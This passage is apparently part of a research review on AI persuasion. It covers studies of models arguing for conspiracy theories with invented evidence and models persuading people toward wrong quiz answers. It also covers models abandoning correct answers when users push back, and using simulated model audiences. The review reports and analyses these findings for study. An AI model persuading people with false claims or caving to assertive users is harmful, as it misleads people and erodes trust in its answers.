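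Costello and colleagues also compared four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. When told to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Their shares of false claims were 40.7%, 82.1% and 88.6%, respectively. Claude therefore persuaded people most with the smallest share of false claims, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 differed most from the others because it mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

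Participants' ratings again did not reflect accuracy. With the safeguards removed, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5), although more of the claims for it were false. Ratings for the standard model followed the same pattern. However, the paper also reports an analysis pooled over all four experiments in which ratings favoured the debunking AI by 0.23 standard deviations. It does not explain the reversal. The newer models may have produced the opposite pattern, or the two conditions may be swapped in the sentence reporting this result.

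### Length and confident wording

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, looked at style as well as quantity. In their main experiment, 708 people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, and another 180 took it alone. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the correct or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they were promoting. The researchers told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

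People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points when the answer was wrong and 3.5 when it was correct. There was less room for a lead on correct answers because human persuaders already got people to choose them 85.1% of the time.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people. It also used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" that express complete certainty. The researchers treated such features as mediators, the steps through which a cause has its effect, and estimated how much of Claude's lead each could account for. When they tested five features together, only maximizers were significant. The researchers suggest that Claude's confidence may explain part of its advantage.

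Of a total lead of 7.9 points in this analysis, maximizers accounted for 1.4 (interval from 0.7 to 2.7) and the number of words for 4.8 (interval from −1.4 to 10.9). The estimate for length is more than three times as large but much less certain. Its lack of statistical significance does not show that length matters less than maximizers.

Other results also count against confident wording as the main cause. DeepSeek v3, tested in a follow-up, used maximizers more often than Claude but had no significant overall lead over human persuaders. That comparison is weak because the human data came from the earlier experiment. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders and still won, and adjusting for maximizers did not reduce its lead.

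### Persuasion over repeated questions

Claude's advantage over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth question. The human persuaders did not become less effective. Claude's decline was significant when it argued for wrong answers (1.6 points per question) but not when it argued for correct ones.

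Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that quiz takers learned to discount the AI after catching it in a falsehood. Quiz takers followed Claude 72.6% of the time before they first stayed at least 80% sure of the correct answer while it argued for the wrong one, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Some of this drop may come from how the researchers divided the questions, since the earlier ones include no such resistance by definition. But in the same comparison for human persuaders, the rate barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

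This seems to conflict with the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which students without feedback kept following an advisor that was always wrong. The difficulty of the questions could explain the difference. People who took the quiz alone got about 70% right, while the students could do little better than guess, so the quiz takers could more often spot a false answer.

Repetitive style is another possible cause. When another LLM counted repeated rhetorical patterns, it found more in the AI's messages than in those written by people. But if readers had grown tired of these patterns, Claude should also have become less persuasive when it was right. That decline was small and not significant, so what readers learned about the source is the better explanation. The advantage of the AI's messages depended partly on how much readers still trusted the writer.

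### How long the effects last

Under the elaboration likelihood model, the AI's effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders if the sheer number of claims acts as a cue, or if long, fast messages leave people no time to object.

In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated their attitudes again five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14% of the original effect), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (5%). The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive (interval from 0.5 to 2.4).

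This is weak evidence against the idea that AI persuasion is unusually shallow. The interval for the remaining human effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, and 1.9 points would be 26% of the original effect, so human persuaders could have kept a larger share of their effect than the AI did. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

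A correction can also immediately reverse persuasion by false claims. After the model without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false information and had another AI rebut its claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The correction discredited both the source and the content, so either could explain the reversal. Outside experiments, persuaders rarely arrange such a correction.

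### What pooled studies can add

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations between LLMs and human persuaders, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This may still be consistent with the AI's clear lead over debaters and canvassers, because the 12 estimates behind the average vary far more than chance would explain (I², the share of the variation not due to chance, is 76%). AI may do better in some settings and people in others.

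Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model family, the subject, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation could explain the variation. None of the three had a significant effect when tested separately, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and I² fell to 36%.

That figure is weak evidence because the statistical model estimates six numbers, a baseline and five adjustments, from only 12 results. In an ordinary regression, five predictors made of random numbers would explain 45% of the variation in 12 results on average (5 ÷ 11). The statistic in a meta-analysis works somewhat differently, but it is also unreliable with so few results.

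Each of the seven studies also has a different combination of model family, subject and format. The joint statistical model has six adjustable numbers, so it can nearly give each study its own average. An apparent effect of conversation could therefore reflect any other feature of the studies that used it, such as the skill of their human persuaders. The estimated effect of format is also unstable. The AI's advantage over people was 0.05 standard deviations smaller in single messages than in conversations when the researchers tested format separately, but 0.49 smaller in the joint model. In the joint model, the GPT-3 family also has a larger advantage over people than the newer GPT-4 family. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the joint model may overfit.

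Their search ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages. The contests with debaters and canvassers came later and used newer models, long conversations and instructions to supply information. They show that AI can beat skilled people under those conditions, and the average of 0.02 no longer describes the best current systems. That average may still be a fair summary for short messages, where a person can write as much as the AI.

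The limited AI's tie with the coached debaters suggests that unequal length and speed could explain much of the disagreement between studies. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences per stage, and without personal data it had no significant lead over people. Claude clearly led in the quiz, where it wrote five times as much as the human persuaders. But in the largest study in the meta-analysis, with 8,411 of the 17,422 participants, Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed politics over several rounds of conversation. The joint model's estimate for that combination is almost zero, so a long conversation does not guarantee an AI an advantage.

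## When the audience is another language model

Almost all of the audiences so far have been people. Researchers also test persuasion on LLMs, partly because models now evaluate each other's arguments in ordinary use. For example, developers use models to grade other models' answers. In "multi-agent debate", several models or copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. If one of these agents changes its answer whenever another disagrees, the debate may settle on a wrong answer, whether or not a person would have resisted.

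Models are also a cheap substitute for human participants. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) used simulated sceptics because its design needed more than 135,000 persuasion trials per model and would have exposed people to propaganda. Rescala and colleagues point out that researchers would otherwise have to repeat slow, expensive experiments for every new model. But models are only useful substitutes if they react to arguments roughly as people do.

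### Rebuttals from a user

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether models treat an argument differently when a user makes it. They had eight models answer, and give their reasoning for, 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five test sets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. The models were DeepSeek V3, three versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and three of Meta's Llama models. When two models disagreed, the researchers used one model's answer to challenge the other's. The challenged answer was right about half the time.

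Each model responded to the challenge in two settings. As a judge, it saw the question and both answers in a single message and picked the more accurate one. In a conversation, it had already given its own answer, and the user then sent the opposing reasoning for it to assess. On average, models accepted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% as judges. Seven of the eight accepted it more often in conversation, and the difference was significant for five of them. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap (86.0% in conversation and 56.5% as a judge). Only GPT-4o mini accepted it less often in conversation (37.6%) than as a judge (46.1%).

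The question, the two answers and the reasoning were the same both times, so better arguments can't explain the difference. This is a source effect, like the effect of a label on a fixed text. But in conversation the challenge also came last, and a request to look again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. Sending the same second message without crediting the reasoning to anyone would help separate these causes.

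Kim and Khashabi also varied how the user phrased the challenge:

| How the model met the challenge | Accepted, all cases | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a judge comparing both answers | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Formal message with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal message with the answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is…" | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
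| "The answer should be…" | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

A user who wrote "The answer should be C" changed the model's answer far more often than one who supplied complete reasoning. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to casual, assertive wording. Casualness alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" is just as casual and changed the answer no more often than full reasoning did. In the formal messages, the user asked the model to assess the answer and consider its own earlier analysis. "The answer should be C" can be read as an instruction, which developers train models to follow.

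In every condition, models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The difference was 24.6 percentage points when they acted as judges and 17.1 points after "The answer should be". Kim and Khashabi describe this difference as the net gain in accuracy, but the rates for wrong and right answers each apply to only about half of the questions. If the answers were evenly split between wrong and right, accuracy would rise by about 12 and 9 points, respectively.

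The quality of the reasoning mattered too. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored both sides' reasoning out of 25 in 319 of the conversations with full reasoning. On average, the challenge scored 0.9 points higher than the original answer when the challenged model had switched, and 2.6 points lower when it had not.

### Debates with names shown or hidden

A model may defer to a user because users often do know better. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) ran debates between five copies of the same model, where that reason does not apply. Each agent saw its own previous answer, labelled as its own, and one other agent's answer, labelled as a peer's. Neither answer was more likely to be right on average.

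Choi and colleagues looked at cases in which an agent and its peer gave different answers. They call the share in which the agent switched to the peer's answer "conformity", and the share in which it repeated its own "obstinacy". A difference between these shares doesn't prove that the labels mattered, since an agent may already have leaned towards the peer's answer.

To separate these causes, they assume that an agent starts with some weight on each answer, *b*ₚ for the peer's and *b*ₒ for its own. Seeing the answers in the debate adds *w*ₚ and *w*ₒ. With *T* as the total weight on all answers afterwards:

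conformity − obstinacy = [(*b*ₚ − *b*ₒ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₒ)] ÷ *T*

Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 2 on the peer's answer and 3 on its own, and the debate adds 4 and 1. It then adopts the peer's answer with probability 6/10 and keeps its own with probability 4/10, a gap of 0.2. Without labels, the agent has no reason to treat the two answers differently, so the debate adds 2.5 to each. The probabilities become 4.5/10 and 5.5/10, a gap of −0.1. The labels therefore account for a difference of 0.3, which Choi and colleagues call the Identity Bias Coefficient. They measure it by running the debate with and without labels.

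The clearest result came from Qwen-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on questions about professional medicine:

| Qwen-32B, medicine | Conformity | Obstinacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shown | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Labels hidden | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.024 |

The coefficient was positive, meaning the model deferred to the peer, in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which favoured its own answers slightly on medicine and more clearly on arithmetic.

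Hiding the labels did not always bring the gap close to zero. On medicine, Llama-8B favoured the peer's answer by 0.151 with labels and its own by 0.157 without them. The theory implies no gap between copies of the same model, so something else, such as answer order or chance, probably contributed.

When Qwen-32B agents answered medical questions, hiding the name labels cut the rate at which a wrong peer talked an agent out of a right answer by 64.3%. The rate at which a right peer corrected a wrong agent fell by only 14.9%. Removing the names is an easy way to improve a multi-agent system.

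The number of peers can also put pressure on an agent. In the baseline condition of *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model sees seven unnamed participants give the same wrong answer before it replies. The study measures the effects of identity labels against that baseline. Its design comes from Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong majority in about 32% of the critical trials.

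### Agreement without persuasion

An agent that changes its answer after reading a peer's might have changed it anyway on a second attempt. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) therefore compares each agent with one that gets the same amount of computation but works alone. The agent working alone serves as a control, as a control conversation does in research on people.

Even when peers cause a model to change its answer, they may not have persuaded it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had given in to a majority. Its tasks depend on an unstated intermediate fact, such as a composer's country of origin when the question asks for that country's capital. In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented the fact behind their original answer alongside the one behind their peers' answer. In a follow-up, the original fact was still detectable in all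 four models after the researchers hid or removed the agents' original answer, so the agents did not need to reread that answer to represent the fact.

People also say things they don't believe in order to fit in, but the result does not establish that the agents privately disagreed, because representing a fact is not the same as believing it. The result does mean that counting changed answers can overstate how many agents the arguments persuaded.

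### Nationality and authorship labels

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) used a much larger version of the fixed-text design. Four models rated their agreement with 4,800 short statements under ten authorship conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The conditions included no stated author, "a person", people from three countries, and various LLMs.

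When no author was given for the statements, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 points for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Source labels may change a model's ratings because the model judges whether an opinion suits its author rather than whether the opinion is right. In one example, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwanese independence 85% when "a person" had written it and 0% when "a person from China" had. It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

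Authorship labels affect models too. In *The human-authorship halo*, reversing the labels on two passages shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points towards the passage labelled as human-written. Thirteen AI models shifted further in the same direction. The preference persisted when the label read "written by an award-winning AI".

### Predicting which side readers take

A model can stand in for human readers only if it can predict how they will react. Rescala and colleagues tested this in 2024 using their dataset of votes from the former debating website. They gave four models a debate and a voter's traits, such as gender, education and party, and asked which side that voter would agree with afterwards. They compared the models with human guessers on 751 votes about abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty.

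GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time and crowdworkers 39.9%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Combining the predictions of all four models raised accuracy to 46.9%.

Much of this modest success may have had nothing to do with the arguments. GPT-4 was right 42.8% of the time when it guessed voters' pre-debate opinions from their traits alone. It was only 1.6 points more accurate when it could read the debate, a difference well within the margin of error. A conventional statistical model trained on other voters' traits and opinions beat every LLM at guessing pre-debate opinions, with an accuracy of 55% or 58% (the paper gives both figures).

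### Human and model verdicts on the same replies

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a better record of persuasion, the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. Chen and colleagues paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then told eight models to play the original poster and say whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

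Half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, was right 53.9% of the time. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.178 and 0.079.

The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, so they shared a way of judging that the posters did not. This is better evidence of a difference between models and people than a low score alone, because one person's reaction to one comment is hard for anybody to predict, and the study had no human guessers for comparison.

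Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 41.7% of the time and models 24.3%, though there were only about 60 such replies, so the human figure could be off by 12 points. Replies that combined logic, emotion and appeals to credibility, such as the writer's profession or a cited authority, persuaded models 65.9% of the time and people 57.1%. Confident words such as "certainly" made replies more persuasive to people but had no reliable effect on models. That makes it less likely that "The answer should be C" worked on models because it sounded confident.

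Models do respond somewhat to personal material. In the live debates run by Jiang and colleagues, turns in which participants told personal stories were the most likely to shift either side's position.

The wording of the task mattered more than any of these features. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when told to play the poster, and about 20% when asked to predict the poster's reaction as an observer (calculated from its published error rates). All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers. A researcher could therefore make the same model appear easy or hard to persuade by changing the instructions.

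### A simulated persuadee with stored beliefs

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a more realistic persuadee. The researchers first had people talk to GPT-5 and report their agreement with a claim after each of its messages. About half barely changed their views, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back.

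Their simulator stores a small network of linked beliefs. The belief that "social media are making people stupid", for instance, depends partly on the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. An LLM splits each message into claims, and each claim slightly shifts the probabilities of the relevant beliefs. The LLM then writes a reply that fits the updated network.

A GPT-5.4 judge rated conversations for human-likeness on a scale of 0 to 100. The simulator's conversations scored 81.3, real people's scored 80.0, and those of an ordinary LLM playing a persuadee scored 64.7. This is evidence that the simulator's conversations look human to another model, which may not detect what a person would.

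The belief network and the ordinary LLM performed much more similarly when compared with people's actual changes in belief. Moore and colleagues matched simulated persuadees to people with similar starting beliefs about one claim and measured how far their final beliefs differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the belief network, 0.145 for the ordinary LLM, and 0.151 when another person was used as the predictor. They treat this as a pilot result, and it gives little reason to prefer the network.

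They also tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. On a 100-point scale, it moved the ordinary LLM 7.6 points more than GPT-5 did, and the belief network 6.9 points less. The naive persuader ranked second of six persuaders with the ordinary LLM and last with the belief network. They did not test it on people, so the belief network's advantage rests on the reasonable but untested assumption that people would have been unmoved.

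### What simulated audiences can replace

When the audience is a model, as in automated grading or debates between agents, tests on models are the right evidence and need no human comparison. For questions about people, simulated audiences can help researchers find confusing instructions, try out an analysis or choose which messages to test on people. They may also detect the strongest features of persuasive text. In the ChangeMyView data, longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models.

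Simulated audiences are a poor basis for choosing the most persuasive message or model, since the ranking can depend on which model simulates the audience. They are also risky for studying audience traits. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating such simulations, lists a comparison by Wang, Morgenstern and colleagues with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups. That team warned that LLMs told to speak for a group can misrepresent it and understate the differences among its members.

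Source effects are particularly hard to transfer between people and models because their causes differ. A person may back down because they trust the speaker, want to avoid an argument or lack the knowledge to object, whereas a model may do so because its training rewarded agreement with users or because it treated a claim as an instruction. The results can therefore differ too. Describing an author as Chinese clearly lowered models' agreement. In the experiment by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, describing an AI as Chinese had no detectable effect on Americans' attitude change, although the tasks were not the same. Models also accepted more of the replies that appealed to credibility than people did. In two sets of human conversations analysed by Moore and colleagues, messages with more of these appeals were associated with less attitude change, though this is only a correlation.

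Even when models and people react in the same direction, as they do to a human-authorship label, the models' reaction adds little evidence about people. Models learn from text in which people praise human work and express distrust of machines, so they may reproduce this stated preference even if it doesn't affect what people come to believe.
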